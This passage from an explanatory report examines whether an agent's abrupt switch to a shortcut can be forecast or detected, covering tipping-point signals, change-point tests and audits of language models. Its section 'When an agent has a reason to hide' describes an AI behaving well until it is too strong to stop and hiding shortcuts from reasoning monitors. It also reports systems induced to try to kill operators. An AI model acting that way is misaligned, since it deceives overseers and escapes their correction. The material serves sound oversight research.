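0.6 × (0.22 × weight × shortfall − 0.07).

Here 0.6 is the learning rate, 0.22 is the strength of the colour input, 0.07 is the penalty, and the shortfall is how far the output is from the correct value. The gate can grow only if weight × shortfall exceeds about 0.32. With a weight of 1.2, a shortfall of 0.27 is enough, but with a weight of 0.4 the shortfall has to reach 0.80. Once the gate opens, training also starts to increase the weight, which makes the gate grow faster, so small, steady adjustments can produce a sudden change in behaviour.

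The researchers' experiments are consistent with this account. Without noise in the training, no network switched abruptly. When they set the weights of 99 new networks by hand to levels typical of networks that later switched, the share that switched rose from 46.5% to 70.7%. Stronger regularisation made switches rarer and later, as expected if it raises the threshold the weight has to reach. Networks without regularisation, or with a type that penalises small gates less, did not reproduce the long and varied delays seen in people. Of 99 larger networks with a layer of 48 units between input and output, 18 switched abruptly.

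The networks showed internal signs well before their behaviour changed. On the first trial on which colour was useful, the colour weights already differed between the networks that later switched and those that did not. Within the next few trials, training was pushing the colour gate about five times as hard in the later switchers (0.05 against 0.01). The gate may also show an ordinary early-warning signal. The net push holding it near zero weakens as weight × shortfall approaches 0.32, so the gate should fluctuate more widely just before it opens. Löwe and colleagues did not test for this.

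### Forecasts and known options

None of the studies of puzzles, mazes and hidden rules raised an alarm while the outcome was still unknown, though some came closer than others.

| Task | Earliest sign before the change | Comparison cases without a change | Test on fresh cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gear puzzles | about 2 minutes | 11 students, and earlier puzzles | none |
| Proofs at a blackboard | over 2 minutes | other moments in the same sessions | none |
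| Corner or colour | about 10 minutes | 25 people | yes, on other participants |
| Rats in mazes | several laps | sessions without a clear change excluded | none |
| Two-input networks | 175 trials on average | 53 networks | 99 new networks with altered weights |

By this standard, only the brain-scanning study made something like a prediction about individuals. The experiment with altered weights provides strong evidence of a different kind, that the early sign helps to cause the switch. The remaining results mostly describe what happened before switches that the researchers had already located, so they do not show how often the same signs appear without a switch. The samples of people and animals were also small, apart from Löwe's.

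A more basic obstacle to applying these findings to the inspection example is that the students, the mathematicians and the people who learnt to use colour all discovered something. Their switches resemble the colleague's trick with the inspection log more than the slow budget cuts. Restless eye movements and unusual moves on a blackboard may be signs of searching for a new option. An agent that has known about the shortcut from the start doesn't need to search for it, so it could switch without showing these signs.

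The internal signs may carry over better. In people, rats and networks, something internal changed before behaviour did. But in people and networks, the researchers detected information about the new strategy, such as the colour of a patch, not how much better or worse it was than the old one. About six of Schuck's participants knew about the colour rule and still did not use it, so someone can know an alternative without being about to adopt it.

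The rats' delay task comes closest to a case where the gap in value between two known options closes gradually. Suppose a rat values a reward at the number of pellets divided by (1 + 0.25 × delay in seconds). One pellet after a second is then worth 0.8, and three pellets after 20 seconds are worth 0.5. The rat chooses the single pellet, which shortens the delay on the three-pellet side by a second. After nine laps that delay is 11 seconds, and both sides are worth 0.8. From then on, a rat that always takes the better side alternates between the two.

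Powell and Redish recognise that a single rule of this kind could produce both phases, although they think it more likely that the rats changed strategy. In either case, the delay is visible on every lap. A researcher who had worked out from earlier sessions how a rat weighs pellets against waiting could estimate when it would value the two sides equally, without any neural recordings. Powell and Redish did not attempt this forecast.

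## When do the signals mislead or disappear?

Most of the evidence for early-warning signals comes from researchers who picked a change that had already happened and examined the data from just before it. Selecting data this way can produce a signal even in a system that was never approaching a threshold.

### Looking only at what collapsed

*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) takes its name from a Californian criminal case. A mathematics instructor testified that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1-in-12-million chance of matching the culprit's description, and the lower courts convicted a man who matched it. The state's Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1968. A person who matches a rare description may well be innocent, because a city of millions can contain several innocent people who match it.

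The equivalent mistake with tipping points is to treat a collapse as proof that something was pushing the system towards a threshold. A stable system can also collapse by chance. Such collapses are rare, but someone who searches the historical record for collapses will find them.

Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations in which individuals are born and die at random. A population above a critical size tends to return to its usual level, and one below it shrinks to nothing. The rules for births and deaths never changed, so no bifurcation was approaching, yet 266 populations collapsed. (The paper gives the total as both 1,000 and 20,000. The larger number fits better with its remark that about 1% of simulations collapse this way.) Boettiger and Hastings calculated Kendall's τ for variance and autocorrelation over the 500 measurements before each collapse. Many of the collapsed populations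 scored significantly higher than populations that survived under the same rules.

These scores are high because a population that is pulled back towards its usual level can reach the critical size only through a quick run of losses. During that run, each measurement is close to the one before it and far from the average, so both indicators rise even though the population's recovery rate has not changed.

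These cases shouldn't count as successful warnings, even though the populations did collapse. When the alarm would have sounded, each population still had a strong pull back to safety, and a collapse was unlikely. Analysts can't cut the final run of losses out of the data, because in a real system they don't know where the resting state is or whether it is moving. Boettiger and Hastings got better results by fitting a model of an approaching fold, which detected no approach in any of the 266 cases, though they warn that this method may have the same problem. Repeated experiments avoid the problem if researchers count every run.

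This objection applies to the eight ancient climate shifts described earlier, which researchers chose because a shift had occurred, and to the rat study that left out sessions without a clear change in behaviour. Selecting logs of an agent's actions in this way could cause the same problem. If 1,000 softmax agents in the inspection example all have temperature 0.5 and face a detection probability fixed at 0.6, about 13 of them will take two or more shortcuts over ten months by chance. An investigator who examined only those 13 might see the start of a trend, although the value gap stayed at 2.

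### Sudden kicks and sliding valleys

Some transitions give little warning even when the analyst avoids this mistake. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) contrasts noise-induced and rate-induced tipping with the ordinary kind, in which the occupied state disappears or loses stability. Noise-induced tipping is caused by a large random kick, and rate-induced tipping by conditions that change too fast.

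The ball in the two-valley landscape can show noise-induced tipping. At a fixed tilt of 0.2, it takes about 350 time units on average to cross. Its recovery rate stays at 1.32, and once it has settled in the valley, it is about as likely to cross in the next unit of time after 300 units as after 10. Variance and autocorrelation have no trend because the landscape doesn't change.

Rate-induced tipping can be pictured as a ball in a valley, where the valley and a hilltop two units to the right of its bottom both slide left without changing shape. Between them, the slope pushes the ball left at a speed of 1 − y², where y is the ball's distance from the midpoint. This speed reaches its maximum of 1 at the midpoint. If the landscape slides at a speed of 0.5, the ball keeps up, trailing the valley's bottom by 0.29. At a speed of 1.1, the ball can't keep up from any position, so the hilltop overtakes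 it and it rolls down the far side. If the landscape stopped at any moment, the valley would still have the same shape and a recovery rate of 2.

The ball recovers more slowly while it trails behind. Its recovery rate falls from 1.41 at a sliding speed of 0.5 to 1 at a speed of 0.75, so a gradual acceleration would give some warning, but a sudden jump from 0.5 to 1.1 would give none.

Agents that adjust in small steps can fall behind when the landscape moves too fast. For example, a local optimiser that moves by a tenth of the slope at each decision falls behind once the landscape slides by more than 0.1 per decision. An exact optimiser can't fall behind this way because it goes straight to the current best option.

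Fast change also weakens the signals when a bifurcation does lie ahead. According to *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping* (2026), rapid change can carry a system far from any resting state, so the standard indicators fail or come too late. A system can also cross a fold briefly and return without tipping. The paper instead measures how far a simplified model of the Atlantic overturning circulation is from the boundary beyond which it will tip.

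Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, estimated how fast conditions can change before the signals fail. They divided the time a simulated system needs to respond by the time over which conditions change. Even with the best choice of window, rising variance and autocorrelation could distinguish systems approaching a fold from stable ones only when this ratio was below about 0.1. They roughly estimated that the ratio under current warming is 0.3 to 6 for the Atlantic overturning circulation, 1 to 4 for the Amazon rainforest and 20 to 300 for the Greenland ice sheet. If the simple model is a fair guide, we should not expect the usual signals to work for any of the three.

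Comparing many places at one moment worked better than following a single average over time. These spatial signals still had some predictive skill up to a ratio of about 1, and they gave fewer false alarms when conditions were moving away from the fold. But they failed when the places were so closely linked that they fluctuated together. The equivalent for learning agents would be to compare many copies that do not influence one another.

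In *An early warning indicator for tipping in a strongly forced system*, Parry, Ritchie and Cox (2026) reconstruct the state the system would settle into if conditions stopped changing. The variance of this reconstructed state rises before the threshold. They report that the method can locate the threshold even for a slow system that has already crossed it but not yet tipped. Their conference abstract gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

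### Many variables, one weak direction

A ball in a valley can lose stability in only one direction, but real systems have many variables, and often only one combination of them is losing stability. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that an observer who measures a mixture of that combination and others that remain stable may see no warning until very late.

Suppose an alarm sounds when the measured variance has risen by half. Near a fold, the variance of the weakening part grows as 1/√distance, so an observer who measures only that part gets the alarm with 44% of the original distance to the fold remaining. If the measurement also includes steady fluctuations whose variance is ten times that of the weakening part at the start, the weakening part's variance must reach 6.5 times its starting value before the total has risen by half. By then only 2.4% of the distance remains, but an analyst who ignored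 the steady fluctuations would still conclude that 44% was left.

In another of their models, the system has momentum. As it approaches the fold, the variance of its position grows without limit, while the variance of its velocity does not change. So whether a signal appears can depend on which variable is measured, which is why the researchers who studied damaged drones recorded rotor speeds. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that a lack of clear signals is no evidence that a system is far from a transition.

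The signals can also be false alarms. *Illusions of Criticality* (Troude, Lera and colleagues, 2024) shows that stable systems can produce all the usual signals far from any bifurcation if some parts influence others more than those others influence them.

A small example shows how. A leading firm's price wobbles around its usual level, and these wobbles push a follower's price with strength c. The leader ignores the follower. Each price, left alone, returns to its usual level at rate 1, and both receive random kicks of size 1. The follower's price then has

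variance = 1/2 + c²/4.

As c rises from 0 to 4, this variance rises from 0.5 to 4.5, and the lag-1 autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.69. Both rise because the follower responds more strongly to the leader, and there is no threshold at any value of c. But an analyst who saw only the follower would conclude that its recovery rate had fallen from 1 to about 0.36 and that a threshold was near. Troude and colleagues also found evidence of such lopsided influence in brain recordings from epileptic seizures, which some researchers have interpreted as tipping points.

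### A stricter test of rising variance

One way to reduce false alarms is to require that variance rises in the particular way that theory predicts. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, developed a method called TIPMOC that does this. As the control parameter u changes, the method fits two curves to the variance measured so far. One is a straight line, and the other is

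variance = a/(u_c − u)^γ + b,

which grows without limit as u approaches a threshold u_c. A standard score compares the fits and penalises the second curve for its extra parameters. If the second curve wins by at least 10 points at three consecutive settings, TIPMOC raises an alarm and gives the fitted u_c as its estimate of the threshold.

Masuda tested the method on simulations with at most 50 settings and 100 measurements at each, and ran each system 100 times. In the selected results below, an estimate counts as close if its error is at most 10% of the distance from the starting point to the true threshold.

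| Simulated system | Threshold ahead? | Average Kendall's τ | Runs with an alarm | Close estimates, among runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two valleys | yes | 0.78 | 100% | 70% |
| Two valleys, uneven steps and slowly varying noise | yes | 0.84 | 99% | 32% |
| Over-harvested resource | yes | 0.68 | 99% | 91% |
| Consumers and their resource | yes | 0.74 | 100% | 21% |
| Steadily growing noise | no | 0.87 | 0% | – |
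| Resource with no fold | no | 0.43 | 0% | – |

In all seven tests with a threshold, TIPMOC detected it in 93% to 100% of runs. It also raised no alarm for the steadily growing noise, which scored higher on Kendall's τ than any of the systems with a real threshold. It was much worse at estimating where the threshold lay, and estimates from the earliest alarms tended to place it too early. In one run that started at 0, the alarm came at 2.70 and the estimate was 3.19, slightly above the true threshold of 3.08.

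No false alarms in 200 runs is a good result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Suppose someone monitors 10,000 systems, of which 100 are approaching a threshold. A method that detects 98% of those would raise 98 correct alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, it would also raise about 149 false ones among the other 9,900, so most of its alarms would be wrong. Assuming that an alarm probably means a transition is coming would be the prosecutor's fallacy again, because a signal that precedes nearly every transition may still occur mostly in systems that aren't approaching one.

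The tests also leave out a difficult case, in which variance accelerates without a threshold. The follower's variance does this if c increases steadily, and the other curve might then fit better than the straight line. Masuda did not apply the method to real data, noting that experimental evidence for variance growing without limit near tipping points is still scarce. Strategy switches pose a further problem because the variance of a softmax agent's choices never exceeds 0.25, so the fitted u_c would have no theoretical link to the point where two options tie. An exact optimiser choosing between separate options has no variance to fit.

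Knowing how a particular transition works can be more useful than a general indicator. *Statistical warning indicators for abrupt transitions in dynamical systems* (Suerhoff, Morr and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of a system in which a slow cycle, like the seasons, drives the state back and forth between two valleys. As the cycle weakens, the system eventually misses a jump and stays where it is. The researchers used trends in four indicators to predict which of 1,000 runs would break down this way. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for runs that broke down and runs that did not, was 87.3%.

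Most of that success came from the timing of the jumps, which happened later and later in the cycle as the breakdown approached. Leaving out jump timing lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for autocorrelation and 0.3 for variance. However, the analysis used all the data up to the first missed jump, so it does not show how early a warning would come.

### When people respond to the danger

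People who depend on a system often act when they see it deteriorating, and this changes the signals. Bauch, Sigdel and colleagues (2016), in *Early warning signals of regime shifts in coupled human–environment systems*, modelled old-growth forests in Oregon together with the people who decide whether to conserve them. In the model, their responses weakened the early-warning signal from the forest and made it ambiguous.

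*Tipping points in coupled human–environment system models* (Farahbakhsh, Bauch and Anand, 2024) gives the likely reason for the weakening. As a forest becomes rarer, people value it more and have more incentive to protect it. A chance loss of trees therefore leads to more conservation, which helps the forest recover and keeps its fluctuations small.

In a simplified model of this effect, a forest recovers from small losses at rate k by itself, and people's responses add a further rate r. The variance is proportional to 1/(k + r). If k falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance rises tenfold when people don't respond (r = 0), but only about 1.8-fold when r = 1.

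The forest really is more stable as long as people keep responding. Even if k fell to −0.2, so that the forest could no longer recover by itself, it would still recover at a rate of 0.8 with their help. But if support for conservation then collapsed, the forest would too. Measurements of the forest give only the sum of k and r, so they can look reassuring even when the forest's recovery depends entirely on r.

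The signals are ambiguous because public support can shift in either direction. In Bauch and colleagues' model, the same signals could come before an era of conservation or before the collapse of both the forest and public support for protecting it. They also describe a system "doomed to criticality", in which people grow complacent when the forest seems safe and respond quickly when it does not. This keeps the forest permanently close to the threshold. An indicator that compares the present with the recent past might then not rise, because the forest was just as close to the threshold in the recent past.

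The evidence that data about people give a better warning comes from a small number of models. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found only a few studies that compared the two kinds of data directly, but in those studies only the human data gave reliable signals, such as the share of conservationists in the forest model and harvesters' average profits in models of shared resources. In a model of disease and vaccination, a machine-learning method predicted tipping better from opinions about vaccines than from the number of infections. This may be because the variable closest to the cause of a transition gives the strongest signal. In the whole-lake experiment, signals appeared earliest in the species directly linked to the added predators.

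### When an agent has a reason to hide

The people in the forest model weaken the early-warning signal by responding to changes in the forest, and an agent that knows someone is watching can do the same by responding to the observer.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme version, the treacherous turn, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose an AI system has goals that conflict with those of its makers. While it is weak, they would correct it or shut it down if it openly misbehaved, so cooperating serves its goals better. As it becomes more capable, it understands this more clearly and behaves even better. Once it is too strong for anyone to stop, it has no more reason to cooperate and pursues its own goals. On this argument, a long record of good behaviour is weak evidence of good intentions, because a system with bad intentions would produce the same record.

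This is a strategy switch like the one in the inspection example, with an added incentive to avoid early lapses. At temperature 0.5 and a detection probability of 0.5, the softmax agent takes the shortcut 12% of the time. If the agent also loses a later opportunity worth 10 when it is caught, the value gap rises from 1 to 6, and the rate of shortcuts falls to about six in a million. The agent still switches to preferring the shortcut, but only when the detection probability falls below 0.2 instead of 0.4.

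Critics reply that imperfect agents will fail visibly first, because early systems will often misjudge whether they are strong enough and whether anybody is watching. Imagine 1,000 agents that always choose what they believe is best, and would take the shortcut if they thought the chance of detection was below 0.2. If their estimates follow a bell curve around the true chance of 0.4, with a typical error of 0.1, about 23 agents will act too early and about nine of them will be caught, which would be a clear warning. With a typical error of 0.05, probably none of the 1,000 would act, so there would be no warning.

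The reply is therefore convincing for agents with poor judgement, but becomes less so as their judgement improves. If visible failures become rarer, the agents' goals may have improved, or the agents may only have become better at judging when to act.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, accept that current systems sometimes fail visibly. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, they note that researchers in controlled experiments have induced AI systems to try to kill their operators. They say this happens partly because the systems still sometimes mistake tests for reality, and they expect these mistakes to end. They also say nobody can tell how much of the behaviour is strategic and how much is role-play.

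Their larger objection is that a warning is useless to people who can't interpret it. OceanGate fitted its submersible *Titan* with acoustic sensors and strain gauges to monitor the hull. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang and the gauges recorded a permanent change. The company continued to dive, and in June 2023 the vessel imploded, killing everyone aboard. This objection applies to any warning system without a good theory of what its readings mean, even if the thing it monitors isn't hiding anything.

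A signal can also disappear without any plan to deceive. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The fall therefore did not mean that the model took fewer shortcuts, though it would have looked like a large improvement to anyone who counted only the openly discussed ones. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

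## Can change-point detection replace an early warning?

An observer who can't foresee a switch may still notice it quickly. Change-point detection uses statistical tests to find when the distribution of a data stream changed. The tests don't require slower recovery or wider fluctuations beforehand, so they work on an exact optimiser that shows no sign of a coming switch. But they need data from after the change, so even a good test detects the switch after a short delay and can't provide the long lead time of a good early-warning signal.

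### Adding up the evidence

The classic test is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in a 1954 paper on inspection schemes. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut in 1% of its choices and would take one in 90% after a switch. The log-likelihood ratio of each choice measures how strongly it favours one rate over the other. A shortcut is 90 times as likely under the new rate, so it scores ln 90 = 4.50. An honest choice is about a tenth as likely under the new rate (10% against 99%), so it scores −2.29.

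CUSUM keeps a running total of these scores:

1. Start at zero.
2. After each choice, add its score to the total.
3. If the total is below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

With a threshold of 8.95, six choices might go like this:

| Choice | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | −2.29 | 0 |
| Shortcut | +4.50 | 4.50 |
| Honest | −2.29 | 2.21 |
| Honest | −2.29 | 0 |
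| Shortcut | +4.50 | 4.50 |
| Shortcut | +4.50 | 9.00, alarm |

Without the reset, a long run of honest choices would delay detection of a later change. After 1,000 honest choices, the total would be about −2,290, and bringing it back to zero would take more than 500 shortcuts.

At this threshold, the alarm nearly always follows two shortcuts in a row. An agent that still takes shortcuts 1% of the time takes two in a row by chance about once in 10,100 choices, while an agent that has switched to taking them 90% of the time does so after 2.3 choices on average.

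### The price of few false alarms

A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the delay. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, worked out how good this trade-off can be. When false alarms are very rare, no test can have an average delay much shorter than

delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) / Kullback-Leibler divergence.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average score of an observation after the change, and measures how much evidence each one provides that the old distribution no longer applies. Lorden judged tests by their delay when the change comes at the worst possible moment. CUSUM approaches his bound on that delay as false alarms become rarer, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion, as *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions*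 (2024) recounts.

The detection delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. Going from one false alarm per 100 observations to one per 10,000 therefore only doubles the delay, because ln 10,000 = 9.21 is twice ln 100. The size of the change affects the delay much more. The table assumes one false alarm per 10,000 observations and a shortcut rate of 1% before the change.

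| New rate of shortcuts | Divergence | Delay by the formula | Shortcuts taken by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.82 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 20% | 0.43 | 21 | 4 |
| 5% | 0.041 | 220 | 11 |

The formula is a leading-order approximation that overstates the delay for small changes. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, give the corresponding rule for CUSUM, in which a threshold of b gives a delay of about b divided by the divergence. A threshold of ln 10,000 does take about 220 observations to catch the rise to 5%, but its false alarms are more than 400,000 observations apart. Lowering the threshold until false alarms actually come once per 10,000 observations cuts the delay to about 110.

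These results also assume that the observations are independent and that the observer knows both distributions. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, tested how much performance is lost when the observer has to estimate the distributions. The detectors had to notice when a language model starts making things up partway through an answer. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, Lorden's formula gives a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens. Itkin's best detectors caught fewer than a third of the cases, and took 11 to 13 tokens in those they caught. The average made-up passage is about 11 tokens long, so many would end before the alarm. Most of the shortfall arose because the detector's score captured less than a quarter of the evidence in the data.

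### When one act does the harm

Change-point detection is easiest when an exact optimiser switches from never taking shortcuts to always taking them. If the observer is certain that the old strategy never produces a shortcut, the first one proves that something has changed. No change-point test could detect the switch sooner, but by then the agent has already taken a shortcut.

Whether it matters that the alarm comes after the switch depends on how the harm accumulates. If each shortcut does a little harm, stopping the agent after two prevents nearly all the damage. A small change can then be worse than a large one, because an agent whose shortcut rate rises from 1% to 5% may take 11 shortcuts before the alarm. But if the shortcut is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a database, the alarm comes too late to prevent the harm. A quick detector can still let people stop other copies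 of the agent before they do the same, but not if they all switch at once.

The delay also grows if the observer sees only some of the shortcuts. In the inspection example, the budget cuts that cause the switch also make it harder to detect for an observer who has only the inspectors' reports. The agent switches when the chance of detection falls to 40%. At that level, a rise in the shortcut rate from 1% to 90% appears in the reports as a rise from 0.4% to 36%, and the formula's delay grows from 2.4 months to about seven. If the chance of detection had dropped suddenly to 5%, the delay would be about 58 months.

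### When the new behaviour is unknown

CUSUM scores each choice using an assumption about how the agent will behave after the change, and a wrong assumption can delay the alarm. The alarm designed for a rise to 90% goes off only after two shortcuts in a row, which takes about 420 choices if the true new rate is 5%. A version designed for 5% would need about 110.

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, detect changes without specifying the new behaviour. Their method tracks the probability of every possible run length, the number of observations since the last change. It also needs a hazard rate, the assumed chance of a change at each step. When a new observation arrives, the method calculates how probable it was under each run length, using only the data from that run. It then uses the hazard rate to split each run length's probability between the run continuing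 and a change resetting it to zero. Finally, it rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose an observer expects a change about once in 100 months and starts with no idea how often the agent takes shortcuts, before or after a change. After 50 months without a shortcut, the probability that a change has occurred is about 6%. One shortcut raises it to 36%, a second in a row to 88%, and a third to 99%. The observer doesn't have to specify a new rate, and the method needs only about one more shortcut to detect the change than the CUSUM designed for exactly this change.

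Adams and MacKay tried the method on 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well, assuming a change about every 250 measurements. The estimated run length fell to zero at points matching the visible jumps between layers of rock. But the assumed frequency of changes, called the hazard rate, is still a guess, and the method does not by itself guarantee any particular false-alarm rate.

### Tests for behavioural shift in language models

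Companies often update language models after testing them, and users may be unable to tell. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that compares the current model with the original on the same prompts. A program scores every answer for some behaviour, such as toxicity, and the test places imaginary bets that the two sets of scores differ.

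The bettor starts with 1 unit of money, and a small neural network learns from earlier prompts which differences to bet on. If the models behave alike, no betting strategy can make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. An alarm at 20 units therefore has a false-positive rate no higher than that, however long the test runs. This guarantee is stronger than CUSUM's, because CUSUM will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. The observer can also set a tolerance, which charges the bettor a small fee per prompt so that betting on trivial differences doesn't make money.

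Richter and colleagues retrained three models to remove their safety training, saving ten versions of each. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more. When they substituted a much better translation model, the test nearly always detected the swap within 100 prompts. The false positive rate stayed below 5% when they compared a model with itself. They acknowledge that the test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, where a model misbehaves only on a rare trigger. The test also needs a program that can score the behaviour, and such a program is hard to build for deception.

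More recent tests look for any change, often at very low cost. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, send a model 800 short requests every few hours and compare the answers with an earlier set. In controlled trials with hourly checks, their system detected a new model, a new version, different software and lower numerical precision at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a reduction in sampling temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test that uses the probabilities a model assigns to its next token. A prompt containing only the letter "x" is enough. On this test, a changed model scored higher than an unchanged one about 91% of the time.

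As Leshin and colleagues explain, the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) looks for prompts on which several tokens are nearly tied for the model's top choice. A slight change to the model can then change the answer, just as a slight change in rewards can change the choice of an exact optimiser near a tie.

An alarm from such a test does not show whether the change matters. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' system flagged a model hosted by the company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved the model to different hardware after a machine failed. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a way to find out what changed. A language model proposes, in plain words, a difference between two models, and a blinded test checks the proposal on new answers.

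A more serious limitation is that these tests detect changes to the model, but an agent can switch strategy when its circumstances change, even if the model stays the same. If the test prompts never mention the weaker inspections, the agent will answer them as it always has. To catch the switch, an observer has to monitor what the agent does in actual use.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for that kind of monitoring. The observer would score each interaction, for example by whether the model refused a request or whether a user corrected it, and run a change-point test on the scores. But interactions depend on one another because users adapt to earlier answers. The mix of requests also shifts over time, so refusals may rise only because people have begun making more harmful requests. Xie suggests testing for a change in how the scores depend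 on the past, which is harder than the simple case CUSUM handles.

### Watching something that moves first

A detector gives advance warning if the observer applies it to something that changes before the harmful behaviour does. The warning time is the time between the two changes minus the delay in detecting the first.

A softmax agent's lapses are an example. Suppose 100 agents like the one in the inspection example each make one choice a month at temperature 0.5. A CUSUM designed to detect a rise in the lapse rate from 1% to 5%, with a threshold of 9.21, would typically raise the alarm about fourteen months before the two options tie. At temperature 0.05, it would do so only about one month before. Exact optimisers would have no lapses, so the alarm would come only when all 100 had switched. An observer would then need different data, such as the agents' own value estimates.

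Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a behavioural measure that changed before performance did. Verma trained a small language model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, using a reward that combined correctness with four other qualities. In four failed runs, the number of search-and-read steps the model took per question became erratic and spiked. The reward held steady at first and fell about fifteen training steps later. In Verma's explanation, reward measures the outcome of an attempt, so it responds only after the behaviour that produces that outcome has broken down.

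The proposed alarm goes off when the number of steps per question exceeds 1.5 times its usual level. When it does, Verma recommends saving a copy of the model at once and then lowering the learning rate, without waiting for the reward to fall. Fifteen training steps would be enough time to do both.

But the evidence is thin. Verma chose the 1.5 figure from the same runs and calls it a rule of thumb. The book does not report how often the measure spiked in runs that went on to succeed, a comparison needed to avoid the prosecutor's fallacy. It is also hard to tell how many of the four runs had a steady reward that then fell, because the book's summary lists one as failed, one as crashed or unstable, and two as having learned nothing.

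Even if the pattern is real, it concerns a learner whose old strategy was breaking down. Its erratic searching resembles the wide fluctuations of a system losing stability more than a deliberate move to an option with a higher reward. An agent that switched directly from one competent search strategy to another might never take an unusual number of steps.

Other measures that move early can be ambiguous. An alarm on falling entropy, for example, would have flagged both a failure and an improvement. In an earlier run of the same search agent, the entropy of its choices fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps as the run failed. In experiments with a larger model, a related measure of internal variety fell while accuracy on held-out problems rose.

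## Can a parameter sweep find the threshold in advance?

A parameter sweep runs the agent, or a copy of it, at settings it has not yet encountered. This can reveal a switch in advance, whereas change-point detection can only confirm one that has already happened. For example, while the real chance of detection is still 0.9, a tester can put a copy in a mock workplace where the chance is 0.3 and watch what it does. The agent doesn't have to slow down, fluctuate or lapse before switching, so the method can work even on an exact optimiser. If the tester knows all the agent's rewards and options, they can calculate the threshold without running anything.

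### Lines and corners

Suppose an agent's reward has the form base + w × extra, where w is a reward weight that someone can adjust. The value of a fixed policy is the discounted sum of its expected rewards, which comes to

value = A + wB.

A fixed policy's value is A + wB, where A is the discounted total of the base rewards it collects and B is the discounted total of the extra rewards. Neither total depends on w, so the policy's value plotted against w is a straight line.

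In one of the training experiments that Xu reviews, Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck used a reward of this kind to teach a language model to keep its reasoning to a requested length. The model earned 1 for a correct answer and lost w for each token by which its reasoning missed that length. A hypothetical policy that is right 60% of the time but misses by 1,000 tokens would earn an average of 0.6 − 1,000w. Another that is right 50% of the time and hits the length exactly would earn 0.5, so the two would tie at w = 0.0001. Aggarwal and Welleck set w to 0.0003, where the second policy would lead by 0.2.

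In the inspection example, the detection probability q acts like a reward weight because each month is independent of the others. Suppose the agent also has a third strategy, a minor shortcut that earns 8 if undetected and 4 if detected. Its expected value is 8 − 4q.

| Detection probability q | Honest work | Minor shortcut | Full shortcut | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 4.4 | 1 | honest work |
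| 0.6 | 6 | 5.6 | 4 | honest work |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | tie |
| 0.4 | 6 | 6.4 | 6 | minor shortcut |
| 0.333 | 6 | 6.67 | 6.67 | tie |
| 0.2 | 6 | 7.2 | 8 | full shortcut |

The agent always chooses the option whose line is highest. The highest stretches of the three lines form the upper envelope, which starts at 10 when q is 0, falls steeply to a corner at q = 0.333, falls more gently to another at q = 0.5, and then stays flat at 6. The agent switches strategy at these corners. Honest work and the full shortcut still tie at q = 0.4, but the agent no longer switches there because the minor shortcut beats both. If q falls from 0.9 by 0.01 a month, the first switch now comes after 40 months instead of 50.

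On an envelope of straight lines, a strategy that is strictly best at two settings is also best everywhere between them, because any rival's line is below its line at both ends and can't rise above it in the middle. So once a strategy leaves the envelope during a sweep in one direction, it never returns.

Parametric linear programming, which Saul Gass and Thomas Saaty developed in the 1950s, finds the corners one after another:

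1. Find the best strategy at the present setting.
2. Work out where each rival's line meets that strategy's line.
3. Move to the nearest meeting point in the direction of change, adopt the rival, and repeat.

At q = 0.9, the agent works honestly. As q falls, the minor shortcut becomes as good as honest work at 0.5, and the full shortcut does at 0.4, so the agent first switches at 0.5, to the minor shortcut. Below that, only the full shortcut improves relative to the minor one, and the two are equal at q = 0.333, where the agent switches again.

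An agent that acts in many situations has too many strategies to list every rival. With 100 situations and two actions in each, there are about 10³⁰ strategies. But a strategy is optimal exactly when the agent can't gain by changing its action in any single situation, so 100 comparisons are enough. Each comparison gives a straight line in w, and the first line to reach zero marks the next corner. However, Katta Murty showed in 1980 that the number of corners can grow exponentially with the size of the linear program.

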